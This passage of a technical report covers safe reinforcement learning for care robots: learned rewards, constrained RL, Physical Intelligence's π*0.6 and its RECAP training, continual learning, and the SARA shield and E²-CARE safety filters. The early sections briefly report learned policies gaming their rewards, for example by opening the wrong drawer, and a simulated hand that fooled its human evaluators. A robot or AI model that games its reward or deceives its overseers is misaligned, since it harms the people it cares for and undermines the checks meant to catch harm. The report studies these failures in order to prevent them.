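Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward in simulation. After each attempt, they moved every object that the instruction did not mention back to its starting place, rendered new images and scored those images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing extra. On the real robot, the policy trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and the right one in 18.3%. The method works for drawers because a simulator can move them back, but it would not help with a harm that leaves no visible trace, such as a strained shoulder.

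Another approach is to change what the reward model learns. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations to predict how a scene should change next. The robot earns more reward when the actual change matches the prediction, so it should earn little for pulling at a stuck sleeve, however long it pulls. They report less reward gaming and better performance than with progress-based rewards, including on real robots. However, the robot could still hurt the person while moving the sleeve up the arm as predicted.

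People can notice things that no current reward model measures, such as a wince or a frightened look. Checking every attempt by hand would remove much of the benefit of a learned reward, but checking a sample is practical. The sample is more useful if it includes the attempts with the highest scores, where gaming is most likely to appear. But the simulated hand fooled the people watching it, and a video does not show how hard a robot is pressing. The person being dressed is often the best source of feedback, provided that they can feel pain and say so.

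### A separate limit on harm

In the dressing formula, progress and force are added together, so enough progress can make up for any amount of force. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps them apart. The designer defines a cost *c* for harmful events alongside the reward *r*, and training looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

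A common solution is to multiply the cost by a weight that changes during training and subtract the result from the reward. The algorithm raises the weight while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below. The designer can then set a limit that a carer would understand, such as the number of hard pulls per dressing, instead of guessing a weight such as 0.1.

In the example of the sleeve caught at the elbow, the cost could be 1 for every time step in which the force exceeds 8 newtons. The hard pull would then have a cost of 1 and the gentle method a cost of 0. If the average cost per snag were limited to 0.1, the robot could use the hard pull in at most one snag in ten, however much time it saved.

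Zhang and colleagues, a separate group from those above, studied this trade-off in a care setting by simulating an assistive robot that had to find its way through a large open-plan kitchen where the obstacles changed position. Their system combined reinforcement learning with planning, a model that predicted what would happen next, and a mechanism for choosing safe actions. It collided less often than an ordinary reinforcement learning robot but earned slightly less reward. That is a good exchange if the lost reward means a slower route and the avoided collision would have been with a person. Because the kitchen was simulated, the study does not show how a real older person would fare in it.

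The main weakness of a limit on expected cost is that it treats many small harms like one large one. Suppose a designer gives brief discomfort a cost of 1 and a broken bone a cost of 1,000, and sets the limit at an average of 0.5 per dressing. Robot A causes brief discomfort in half of all dressings and never does anything worse. Robot B causes no discomfort, but it breaks a bone once in 2,000 dressings. Both average 0.5 per dressing, so both are within the limit. If robot B dressed 100 people twice a day, it would break about 37 bones a year.

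The designer could raise the penalty for a broken bone, but would then have to decide how many moments of discomfort are as bad as a fracture. Another option is to limit the average penalty in the worst 1% of dressings. This average is 1 for robot A and 50 for robot B, so a limit of 5 would allow A and exclude B. However, training or testing has to include some of those rare cases. The new policy carried out 168 dressings with volunteers, and in that many dressings there is a 92% chance that robot B would break no bones.

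## A robot that goes on learning in use: π*0.6

The dressing robot had finished learning before its final test, but other robots go on learning from the work they do. A prominent example is π*0.6, which the company Physical Intelligence announced in November 2025. It is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It controlled a pair of stationary arms that made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry, including in real homes. It shows how reinforcement learning works on physical robots, although it is not a care robot and its tasks did not involve touching anyone.

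### How the training works

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained π*0.6 with a method they call RECAP. They first train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then on demonstrations of the one task the robot is to improve at. The robot then attempts this task by itself. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the team retrains the model on all the recordings, including the failures.

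A label for a whole attempt does not show which movements helped. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model (2025) gives the example of a robot that grips part of an espresso machine at the wrong angle but fails only later, when it tries to insert the part. RECAP therefore uses a value function, a second network that predicts from the camera images how the rest of the attempt will go. More exactly, it predicts the total reward still to come, where the reward at each step is

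$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

Here *C*fail is a large penalty. The robot takes 50 steps a second. If an attempt is going to succeed, its value is minus the number of steps left, so the quickest success gets the highest reward.

The *advantage* of an action measures whether the next 50 steps, or one second, went better than the value function predicted:

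$$A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{49}r_{t+k}+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

*V*(*o*) is the prediction from observation *o*. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 3,000 more steps, so the value is −3,000. The robot loses 50 points over the next second whatever happens.

| What happens in the next second | Steps left, by the new prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The sleeve folds neatly | 2,900 | −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50 |
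| The work goes as predicted | 2,950 | −50 − 2,950 + 3,000 = 0 |
| The robot crumples the shirt | 3,200 | −50 − 3,200 + 3,000 = −250 |

During training, most recorded actions carry a short text label marking the advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is working, the label is always positive, so the model produces the kind of movement that tended to turn out well. The team usually set the cutoff for a positive label so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts qualified, rather than setting it at zero. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, only about 10% qualified.

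Because the label has only two values, a brief hesitation and a movement that ruins the attempt can both count as negative. This matters little when the robot is folding a shirt, but if it were dressing someone, a pause and a movement that wrenched the person's wrist could get the same label.

### How much the robot practised and improved

The table shows how much experience the team collected after the demonstrations.

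| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Laundry of 11 types | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

In the 2025 version of the paper, the main text describes the 600 box attempts as the robot's own, but an appendix describes them as demonstrations.

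The researchers measured the success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour. On the two hardest tasks, mixed laundry and espresso, adding the robot's experience to its training more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except mixed laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and, in a home that was new to it, folded unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours without interruption.

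A robot that dressed someone twice a day and failed 10% of the time would still fail 73 times a year. Most of the box failures happened because time ran out, which does no damage to a box, but a robot that ran out of time while dressing a person could leave them with one arm in a sleeve.

RECAP can also remove a particular fault. The team laid a T-shirt out in a way that often made the robot fold it wrongly, then ran two training rounds of 600 attempts each. Afterwards the robot folded the shirt correctly, with its collar facing up, 97% of the time. This is encouraging for faults that developers know about and can reproduce safely, but they could not repeat a painful pull on an older person's shoulder 1,200 times to remove it.

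### Successors in 2026

Researchers have since made this kind of learning faster and applied it to more robots. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the movements that model proposed. The small network learned during the robot's practice, using 15 minutes to 5 hours of data per task. It made the hardest part of some tasks up to three times faster and raised the success rate for driving in a screw from 20% to 65%.

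In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to update one policy from the experience of 16 two-armed robots, and sent new versions back to the robots as they worked. The average success rate across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, reached 95%. Their value function predicts a range of possible outcomes because a single average can obscure rare successes worth repeating. A care robot would need the same method so that its predictions account for rare injuries that an average could obscure.

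*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools the experience of up to 96 robots. It trains the robots to imitate actions from their successful attempts instead of using standard reinforcement learning, and uses failed attempts to choose which actions they practise most. The success rate for packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. During the 96-robot run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once per 35 hours of work for each robot. The affected robot restarted while the others carried on, which works for packaging phones but would be a problem if the robot were holding someone's sleeve.

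None of these three projects involved care. One of Physical Intelligence's partners has laundry-folding robots in homes and laundromats, where remote specialists sometimes intervene, but these robots do not dress people. The closest example of learning on people is still the dressing study by Hao and colleagues, who updated their policy once, using recordings of young volunteers. There appears to be no published case of a robot continuing to learn by reinforcement while it dressed, fed or lifted an older person.

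### Exploration with a person within reach

To improve, a robot has to explore, which means trying actions other than the one that currently seems best. Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration relatively naive, since it relies on randomness in the policy and on operators' corrections. *WCM* (2026) describes a team that trained its robot mainly on stored experience, partly out of concern that new attempts could damage the robot's arm or motors. A care robot trying new actions could also injure a person, which would be more serious than damage to the robot.

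Xu and colleagues kept exploration close to the large model's proposals. Their small network learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(x,a)-\beta\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^{2}\right]$$

where *Q* is the predicted reward for carrying out movement *a* in situation *x*, *ã* is the movement that the large model proposed, and β sets the penalty for departing from it. Removing the penalty reduced performance more than any other change they tested. When they instead stopped showing the small network the large model's proposals, the robot drifted early in training, failed more often and occasionally behaved in degenerate ways.

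Even with the penalty, the robot found a new technique. If an Ethernet plug did not go in at the first attempt, the robot pressed on it and wiggled it, which no demonstration had shown. This worked well for a plug, but a robot that did the same with a sleeve caught at the elbow would press and twist the person's arm. The penalty limits how far a movement departs from the proposal, but when something is stuck, a small change in movement can cause a large change in force.

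Suppose that the compliant arm described earlier, with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, explores by shifting its gripper's target at random at each one-second step, with a standard deviation of 1 cm along the direction of pull. If the sleeve is stuck, a shift of 3 cm or more towards a harder pull adds at least 6 newtons. Such a shift happens in only one step in 740, but a dressing that lasts 60 steps has an 8% chance of including at least one. Limiting each shift to 1 cm would keep the extra force to 2 newtons, but the robot would learn more slowly.

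Developers can also let a robot explore where nobody can be hurt. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that severe failures are rarer in a robot's ordinary attempts than in data collected by deliberately causing slips and displacing objects. A care robot could practise recovering from such failures on a mannequin, although a mannequin doesn't flinch or pull away as a person might.

### Corrections that come after the mistake

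In RECAP, the operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake, so the correction usually comes after the mistake has begun. This is soon enough with laundry, because the operator can smooth out a crumpled shirt and the robot can learn from the recording what to do next time. When the robot is caring for a person, the mistake may harm them before the operator corrects it, even if the correction helps protect others later.

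Suppose a sleeve catches while the gripper's target position keeps moving at 10 cm per second, and the operator needs 0.7 seconds to notice and take over. With the same stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the pull grows by 14 newtons in that time. An automatic force limit is therefore a better first defence, and the operator is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a person becoming frightened.

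The policy may not react quickly enough either. Xu and colleagues' large model plans one second of movement at a time, and the robot typically carries out the first 0.4 seconds before planning again. Amin and colleagues report that their model takes 0.10 to 0.15 seconds to compute its movements on a data-centre processor. A robot with similar delays might take about half a second to respond to someone who flinched just after it began a plan.

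Operators also find it harder to correct the robot as it improves. Amin and colleagues collected no corrections for T-shirts and shorts because the robot was nearly as fast as the expert who would have corrected it. They labelled every correction as positive, although they acknowledge that operators do not always choose the best action. An operator who snatched the robot's arm away in alarm could teach it to make the same sudden movement.

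### What a success label leaves out

Labellers judged each laundry attempt on qualities such as the fold and where the robot placed the item, then combined these judgements into one label. A care developer could add the person's comfort to the list. If the labeller marked every attempt at dressing someone as a failure when the person winced, the value function might learn to recognise the movements that lead to wincing.

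But the reward also favours speed. Suppose that a gentle dressing takes 3,000 steps and a rough one 2,400, and that one rough dressing in 100 hurts enough for someone to label it a failure. The average rewards are

$$\text{gentle: }-3{,}000\qquad\text{rough: }-2{,}400-0.01\,C_{\text{fail}}$$

The gentle dressing gets a higher reward only if the penalty *C*fail is above 60,000, which is 20 times the total deducted for a gentle dressing. If nobody notices the pain, no penalty is large enough to make the gentle dressing's reward higher.

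Human labellers will always miss some discomfort, such as a strained shoulder that does not hurt until the next day. Attempts that hurt someone but are labelled successes are especially dangerous in a system like the one in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, because the robots copy the actions in successful attempts. One painful attempt at dressing a person could influence every robot that shares the policy. Learned reward models, discussed in the previous section, could replace the human labeller but do not yet detect discomfort reliably.

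### Which version has been checked

Each round of learning produces a new policy, so tests of the old one may no longer apply. RECAP starts each round from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version, because Amin and colleagues found that this prevented drift over repeated rounds. The new policy may therefore behave differently even in situations where the old one worked well. It can also be worse for a time, as when box throughput fell after the first round before doubling in the second.

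Testing a policy thoroughly takes longer than training it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 120 test trials per task, on robots that had not supplied training data. By the same calculation as for the New Hampshire pilot, 120 dressings without an injury would rule out only injury rates above about 2.5%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 injury-free dressings. If robots dressed 20 people twice a day, that would take almost 11 weeks, so a policy that changed every week would always change again before it had been tested enough.

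It may also be unclear which version a robot is running. In the 96-robot study, robots doing the same task could run different versions while learning continued. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets developers run the company's models over the internet, and says the company can update them rapidly. A care developer using such a service would need a guarantee that the tested version will stay in place until the next one has passed its tests. The robot should also record its version with every movement, so that investigators can trace an injury to the version that caused it.

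### Freezing, tested batches and continuous learning

A developer can freeze the policy before sale, update it in tested batches or let it learn continuously in the home. Freezing makes the evidence easiest to interpret, because the robot in the home has the same policy as the one in the tests, and each month without an injury adds to the case that it is safe. Freezing may also sacrifice less performance as general models improve. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that matches specially trained models on a wide range of tasks.

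The main objection is that people change. Someone who could lift an arm to shoulder height in spring may manage only chest height by autumn, and a policy that suited them in spring could then strain the joint. A care robot that cannot adapt to such a decline is unsafe. *Learning while Deploying* argues that robots are slow to adapt to changed conditions when data collection, training and deployment are separate stages.

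This is a strong argument that the robot should adapt, but not necessarily that it should keep learning. A robot with a frozen policy can still respond to the arm's current position. A carer can lower the robot's speed, force limit or range of movement, much as carers could change the protocol of the 2020 dementia-care robot. The robot can also be programmed not to dress someone whose movement is outside the range the developer tested.

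Updating in batches lets the policy itself improve and leaves time for checks. The developer can test each new version on mannequins and volunteers, compare it with the old one, release it to a few homes first and return to the old version if problems appear. RECAP already works in batches, though Amin and colleagues chose this for convenience, not safety. Each round took on average about 200 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, and safety tests would add to that, so frequent updates for one person would be expensive.

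Continuous learning could fit the robot most closely to one person's body and habits, but it would be slow in a home. Xu and colleagues' robots needed only 15 minutes to 5 hours of data. Two dressings a day of a minute and a half each provide 3 minutes, so collecting that much would take 5 to 100 days. Their robots also made 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which would take 200 to 500 days at two a day. A frail person's condition can change much sooner. Sharing data between homes would speed up learning, but the robot might then learn from stronger people to pull harder than a frail person can bear.

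A person's decline can also make the feedback misleading. If someone with dementia gradually stops complaining, a robot that learns from complaints will receive better feedback even if its handling has not improved. It could then become rougher when the person is least able to object.

For a robot that touches frail people, the most defensible choice at present is to update it in tested batches and let a carer adjust its settings. Continuous learning is easier to justify for choices such as when to offer a drink or how fast to approach, if the developer has tested the whole range of options open to the robot. After a sudden change in the older person's health, such as a stroke or a fracture, the robot should stop helping with physical tasks until someone has reassessed what is safe, because it could not gather enough experience in time.

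## Keeping a learned arm within contact limits: SARA shield

Nobody can read a learned policy's weights as rules, and thorough testing after every update could take weeks. With a safety filter, the developer avoids part of this problem by leaving the policy unverified and placing a smaller, conventional program between it and the motors. This program allows a movement only if it can show that the movement is safe. The proof is about the filter and its model of the arm and the person, so it still holds if the policy changes or makes a bad choice.

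*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes such a filter for an arm trained by reinforcement learning. The filter uses reachability analysis, which computes every position the arm or the person could occupy within a given time, under stated assumptions. Thumm and Althoff tested it only in simulation, with an arm on a workbench and a recording of someone using a wrench. The work did not involve care or older people.

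### One control cycle

The policy chooses a new target for the arm's joints every 200 milliseconds. The filter runs every 4 milliseconds, because a person can move a long way in a fifth of a second. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The filter takes the next 4 milliseconds of the movement towards the policy's target and adds a complete stop along the same path.
2. It computes the space that the arm would sweep through before coming to rest.
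3. It computes the space that the person could reach in the same time, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap at any moment before the arm has stopped, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds of movement. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the filter verified in the previous cycle.

The arm therefore always has a verified stop available. It starts at rest, which counts as safe, and each later cycle either produces a new verified stop or uses the old one. By induction, the guarantee holds indefinitely.

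Suppose that an arm is moving at 1 metre per second straight towards someone's hand and needs 0.2 seconds to brake evenly to a halt. The smallest gap at which the filter will let it continue is

$$d=v_{\text{person}}(\Delta t+t_{\text{brake}})+v_{\text{arm}}\left(\Delta t+\frac{t_{\text{brake}}}{2}\right)=2\times0.204+1\times0.104\approx0.51\ \text{m}$$

If the hand is 60 cm away and stays still, the arm continues for about 22 cycles before the check fails, then stops about 41 cm from the hand. If the hand started moving toward the arm at 2 metres per second when braking began, it would reach the arm just after the arm had stopped. A 50-millisecond delay in measuring the hand's position would add 10 cm to the required gap.

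### Limiting energy instead of forbidding contact

A filter that stops the arm before anyone can touch it prevents the robot from dressing or feeding a person, or even handing them a cup. In December 2024, Thumm and colleagues introduced SARA shield, which keeps the same cycle but allows contact if the arm is moving gently enough. They revised the paper in 2025 and published it in a robotics journal in 2026.

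For each part of the arm and each part of the body, the filter first checks whether contact is possible. If it is, the kinetic energy of the arm has to satisfy

$$T_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q_i^{\top}B(q)\,\dot q_i<\begin{cases}T_{\text{free}} & \text{if the body part can move away}\\ T_{\text{clamp}} & \text{if the arm could trap it}\end{cases}$$

This is the kinetic energy formula ½*mv*² extended to a machine with several joints. *B*(*q*) describes how the arm's mass is distributed in its current pose *q*. The vector *q̇ᵢ* contains the speeds of the joints up to part *i*. Joints further out do not move that part, so their speeds are set to zero.

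The limits depend on the body part and the shape of the tool. Those for blunt contact come from the industrial standard discussed earlier, and those for sharper shapes come mostly from laboratory tests on animal tissue. The last column below gives some of these limits as speeds, based on the 4.26 kg effective mass that Thumm and colleagues calculated for their arm at the point of contact. The filter may require a lower speed because it also counts energy from movement in other directions.

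| Contact | Energy limit | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Edged tool, trapped hand | 0.02 J | 10 cm/s |
| Edged tool, free hand | 0.375 J | 42 cm/s |
| Blunt tool, hand | 0.49 J | 48 cm/s |
| Blunt tool, chest | 1.6 J | 87 cm/s |
| Blunt tool, face | 0.11 J | 23 cm/s |

### How the filter recognises clamping

The arm can clamp a hand against a fixed object, such as a table, or between two of its own parts. The filter treats clamping as possible when the space the hand could reach overlaps both the arm and the object, or two parts of the arm.

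This test alone would slow the arm almost constantly in close work, so Thumm and colleagues added three exceptions. Clamping is impossible if the gap is wider than the body part, using a size that 95% of people do not exceed. It is also impossible if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the relevant surfaces, or if the arm's design prevents the two parts from closing on each other. When one hand could lie on top of the other, the filter adds their thicknesses and applies the lower of their limits.

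In a care setting, the fixed surfaces would include the bed, the armchair and its armrests. The filter needs a map of them, and if someone moves a wheelchair after the mapping, the filter could class a contact as free when the person is actually trapped. It would also class a contact as free if the person had space behind them but was too weak to move away.

### Tests of speed, force and energy

To measure how much the filter slows an arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot. They then simulated a six-jointed Schunk arm moving back and forth among the recorded people under different safety methods. The table shows the share of its normal movement that the arm completed with a blunt tool.

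| Safety method | Movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment, as in the 2022 filter | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Limit speed according to effective mass | 83.4% |
| SARA shield without recognition of free contact | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

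On the real arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% and the last-moment stop 55.9%. The movements were scripted, so these tests did not involve reinforcement learning. Sharp and blunt tools gave almost the same results. This is odd because the published limits for blunt contact are the same whether or not a hand is trapped, so they cannot explain why recognising free contact helped with a blunt tool.

The researchers then had the arm strike a force-measuring device 100 times, using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. No reading exceeded its limit. No standard gives force limits for the three sharper shapes, so the researchers calculated them from their own energy limits. The result shows that the filter enforces its limits, but not that the limits prevent injury. The researchers entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand, so the test did not check whether the system could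 track a person.

In another test, the arm struck pendulums of different weights, and the height of each swing showed how much energy the pendulum had received. This energy was always below the limit. At higher speeds it was well below, which Thumm and colleagues suggest may be because the collision was not perfectly elastic. If so, the arm had more energy than the swings showed.

Other developers have begun to use the limits. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checked a factory robot against them and found a peak energy of 0.295 J, below the 0.49 J limit for blunt contact with the hand.

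### Training with the filter in place

A filter can also protect people while a robot is learning, when its movements are most erratic. In Thumm and Althoff's first simulated experiment, the arm had to reach random targets. It hit the person in about 20% of attempts without the filter, but with the filter it never hit the person while moving. Both versions eventually reached about 65% of their targets, although the unfiltered one learned slightly faster.

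In the second experiment, the person blocked the direct route to the target. Any collision ended the attempt, so the unfiltered policy rarely got far enough to learn anything useful and never learned to reach the target. The filtered policy learned to go round the person.

Frequent interventions can make a robot's movements jerky. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the filter intervened in 10 of every 400 steps of a trained policy in a simulated reaching task. In a simpler task, subtracting 0.01 from the reward for each intervention made no difference, while subtracting 0.1 led the policy to avoid interventions at the expense of the task. Checking the whole of each proposed movement in advance, and replacing it if it was likely to trigger a stop, worked better. This reduced interventions to about 1 in 400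 steps with little or no loss of performance.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce the performance a policy eventually reaches. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it would make a later failure unavoidable. It also assumes that the environment's behaviour does not change over time and that the robot keeps using the same filter after training. SARA shield is stricter than a perfect filter because the only way out of danger it recognises is stopping along the planned path. It may therefore block a movement that the arm could have followed with a safe sidestep. The assumption of an unchanging environment also fails if the person's illness progresses.

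Keeping the same filter lets the policy learn to work within it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that learn to avoid unnecessary interventions. But a policy that has always had a filter may never have learned to avoid people by itself, so it could be especially dangerous if the filter failed.

A different problem can arise when a filter added after training pushes the robot into situations the policy was not trained on. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues studied this in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), using policies trained by imitation. Their filter slows or stops the arm but keeps it on its path. In a task where the arm sorted blocks beside a person, it succeeded in 80% of attempts with this filter. It succeeded in 43% with a control barrier function, a method explained in the next section, because that filter often pushed the arm off its path.

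The safety filter does not make a robot good at its task. In *Human-Robot Gym*, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) trained simulated arms with the filter always on. The arms learned to reach for objects and move them, but not to take an object from a person's hand.

### What the guarantee assumes

SARA shield guarantees that, if its assumptions hold, the arm's kinetic energy is below a stored limit whenever part of the arm could touch a person. The limit depends on the body part, tool shape and type of contact involved. The project's software page, TUMcps' *SARA shield*, lists the settings a developer must enter for each installation, including the person's maximum speed, the error and delay of the sensors, the surroundings and the shape of the tool. A wrong setting can invalidate the guarantee without any visible sign.

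The system needs a measurement of where the person is, with a stated margin of error. Motion capture can provide this in a laboratory, but a home robot would probably rely on its own cameras, and a sleeve can hide the elbow from them. At the 1.6 metres per second that SARA shield assumes, an elbow last seen half a second ago could have moved 80 cm. The filter would have to treat most of the space around the person as occupied, so the arm would move very slowly or stop. The dressing robot's camera system updated only about once a second, which would make this worse. It would be more dangerous if the tracker estimated the hidden elbow's position and reported the estimate as a precise measurement, because the filter would then allow movements based on the wrong arm position.

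The assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from a standard for placing safeguards around machinery. It is reasonable for a worker reaching across a bench, but an older person may fall, and someone whose legs give way exceeds that speed after dropping about 13 cm. A spasm may also exceed it.

Thumm and colleagues also assume that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact. In the first 2022 experiment, about 10% of attempts ended with the simulated person walking into the stationary arm, which counted as safe. A worker could reasonably be expected to avoid a stationary arm, but a person with dementia or poor sight might walk into it and fall.

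The energy limits are uncertain for frail people, as an earlier section explained. A developer could lower the filter's limits for someone with thin skin without retraining the policy. Energy rises with the square of speed, so cutting every limit to a quarter only halves the permitted speed.

The model of the arm also has to be accurate. It treats the arm's parts as rigid and includes the mass of the motors. If the robot picks up a full kettle that the model leaves out, the arm carries more energy than the filter calculates and takes longer to stop. Worn brakes or a failed motor could have the same effect, which the proof doesn't rule out because it covers only the planned stop, not whether the hardware carries it out.

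### When the task itself requires contact

Limiting kinetic energy works best for the first moment of an accidental bump, but in dressing, most of the danger comes from a slow pull. A gripper with an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 5 cm per second has a kinetic energy of 0.005 J, below every limit in the table. If it then pulls on a caught sleeve with a steady 18 newtons for 10 cm, the motors deliver 1.8 J to the sleeve and the person's arm, more than the limit for a blow to the chest. The filter would allow this because the arm never moves fast.

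SARA shield relies on a separate system to handle lasting force. In the tests, a force sensor on the end of the arm triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, proposes a more elaborate scheme for choosing how a robot should react to an unexpected collision. The proof about kinetic energy covers neither the sensor-triggered reaction nor this scheme, so a dressing robot would still need the limits on force and joint position described earlier.

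*ContactRL* (2025) applies an energy limit to reinforcement learning for tasks where contact is intended, with the aim of keeping the force below 50 newtons. But the force depends on what the arm hits as well as on its energy. If the tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness *K*, the peak force is

$$F=\sqrt{2KT}$$

An impact of 0.1 J produces about 45 newtons if the stiffness is 10 newtons per millimetre, and about 89 newtons if it is 40. A single energy limit therefore allows more force on a bony shin than on a soft thigh. It can also be too strict. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* points out that the body absorbs only part of a robot's energy, so calculating the risk as if it absorbed all of it gives an overestimate.

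Contact limits can be very small when a robot feeds someone. Römer and colleagues set a limit of 0.001 J for a fork, in case it touched an eye. For an effective mass of 4 kg, this allows a speed of only about 2 cm per second. Without the filter, the arm exceeded the limit in 85% of time steps. With the filter, it never exceeded the limit, and the robot succeeded in 63% of 30 attempts, the same rate as without it. Those attempts used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The researchers also tried the robot on a real person but did not measure a success rate.

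The limit treats the head as free to move, which may be wrong for someone lying against a pillow. It also restricts only the fork's motion. A person's head, weighing about 4.5 kg, carries 0.09 J if it jerks forward at 20 cm per second, 90 times the limit for the eye. A softer utensil would reduce this danger more reliably than a slower arm.

SARA shield has limits for four tool shapes: blunt, wedge, edge and sheet. None of them describes a razor, which can cut by sliding sideways with almost no energy directed at the skin. The calculation also leaves out heat. Very hot soup can burn someone's mouth even when the spoon is barely moving, so the robot would need to measure the soup's temperature and avoid serving it if it is too hot.

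### When stopping is harmful

The proof depends on a stationary arm being safe. This is usually true of industrial arms, but in care a sudden stop can itself cause harm. If the arm in the earlier example is carrying tea in a mug 8 cm wide, braking at its rate of 5 metres per second squared tilts the tea's surface by about 27 degrees and raises it by about 2 cm at one side. A mug filled to less than 2 cm from the rim would spill, perhaps onto the person the robot stopped to protect. Gentler braking would prevent the spill, but the filter would have to start braking sooner.

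Stopping midway can also trap someone, as with the half-on sleeve described earlier. A fork that stops inside a mouth is dangerous if the person starts to cough, so the robot should withdraw it. A limit on the arm's total kinetic energy would slow this retreat as much as an approach. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) proposes limiting only the energy directed towards the expected contact. In its experiments, the arm reached about four times the peak speed that a limit on total energy allowed. This would help a robot back away quickly, provided it knows where the person is and nobody is behind it.

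Lifting is the hardest case because a robot that stops with someone in its arms leaves them suspended, possibly in pain and unable to get down. The person is safe only once they are resting on a bed or chair, so the filter would have to verify the whole movement to that point. If that took 5 seconds, anyone else in the home could cover 8 metres at the assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second. In most homes, the filter would have to allow for a carer or visitor getting in the way, so it could never approve the lift. A developer could keep other people out of the room or design the robot to hold someone comfortably until help arrives, but would then have to show that the measure works.

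## Safety rules applied during each care task: E²-CARE

SARA shield limits how hard a robot arm can hit someone, but it has no rule against pointing a knife at a dinner guest or blocking the view of the television. Such rules depend on what the robot is holding, who is in the room and what they are doing. *Embodiment Meets Environment*, presented by Wu and colleagues at Cornell University in July 2026, describes E²-CARE, a system that draws up rules for each step of a care task and corrects the robot's movements to fit them.

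E²-CARE does not generally use reinforcement learning. Its feeding movements come from a library of ready-made skills with adjustable settings. For cutting and peeling, the Cornell team took π0.5, an earlier vision-language-action model from the makers of π\*0.6, and trained it further on 300 demonstrations. But E²-CARE's safety filter corrects the robot's commands however the robot produces them, so a developer could also apply it to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

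### From a map of the room to a list of rules

The system first builds a scene graph, a map that stores each object, person and part of the robot as a separate item with a shape and a label. The graph also records relations, such as one object touching another. When the robot picks up a tool, its entry changes, so the system can treat a gripper holding a knife differently from an empty one. A language model removes items irrelevant to the task, and a conventional planning program puts the skills in order.

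Each skill then gets a set of rules. Each rule specifies a part of the robot, an object or person, a quantity to measure (such as distance, orientation or speed) and a limit.

Engineers write the *hard rules* in advance, and the robot must never break them. For cutting, these rules keep the joints within their range, the robot's parts 5 cm apart and the whole robot at least 10 cm from any person. A language model writes the *soft rules* from the map, the task and the user's stated preferences, and the robot may relax these rules if necessary. When someone is eating in front of the television, for example, the soft rules limit the arm's speed and keep the arm out of the space between the person and the screen.

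Wu and colleagues do not list the rule about where a knife points among their hard rules for cutting, so it appears to be soft. If it is, the filter could relax it when rules conflict, and a developer would do better to make it hard.

### How the filter limits the approach speed

The filter turns each rule into a control barrier function *h*, which is positive or zero while the robot keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. For the distance rule, *h* is the distance to the person minus 10 cm. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

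$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a constant that the designer chooses. The arm may approach the person, but it has to slow down as the margin shrinks.

If the arm is 14 cm from someone, *h* is 4 cm. The arm may then approach at up to 10 × 4 = 40 cm per second if α is 10 per second, but only 4 cm per second if α is 1 per second.

| Distance to the person | Margin *h* | Speed limit if α = 10 | Speed limit if α = 1 |
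|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm | 4 cm | 40 cm/s | 4 cm/s |
| 12 cm | 2 cm | 20 cm/s | 2 cm/s |
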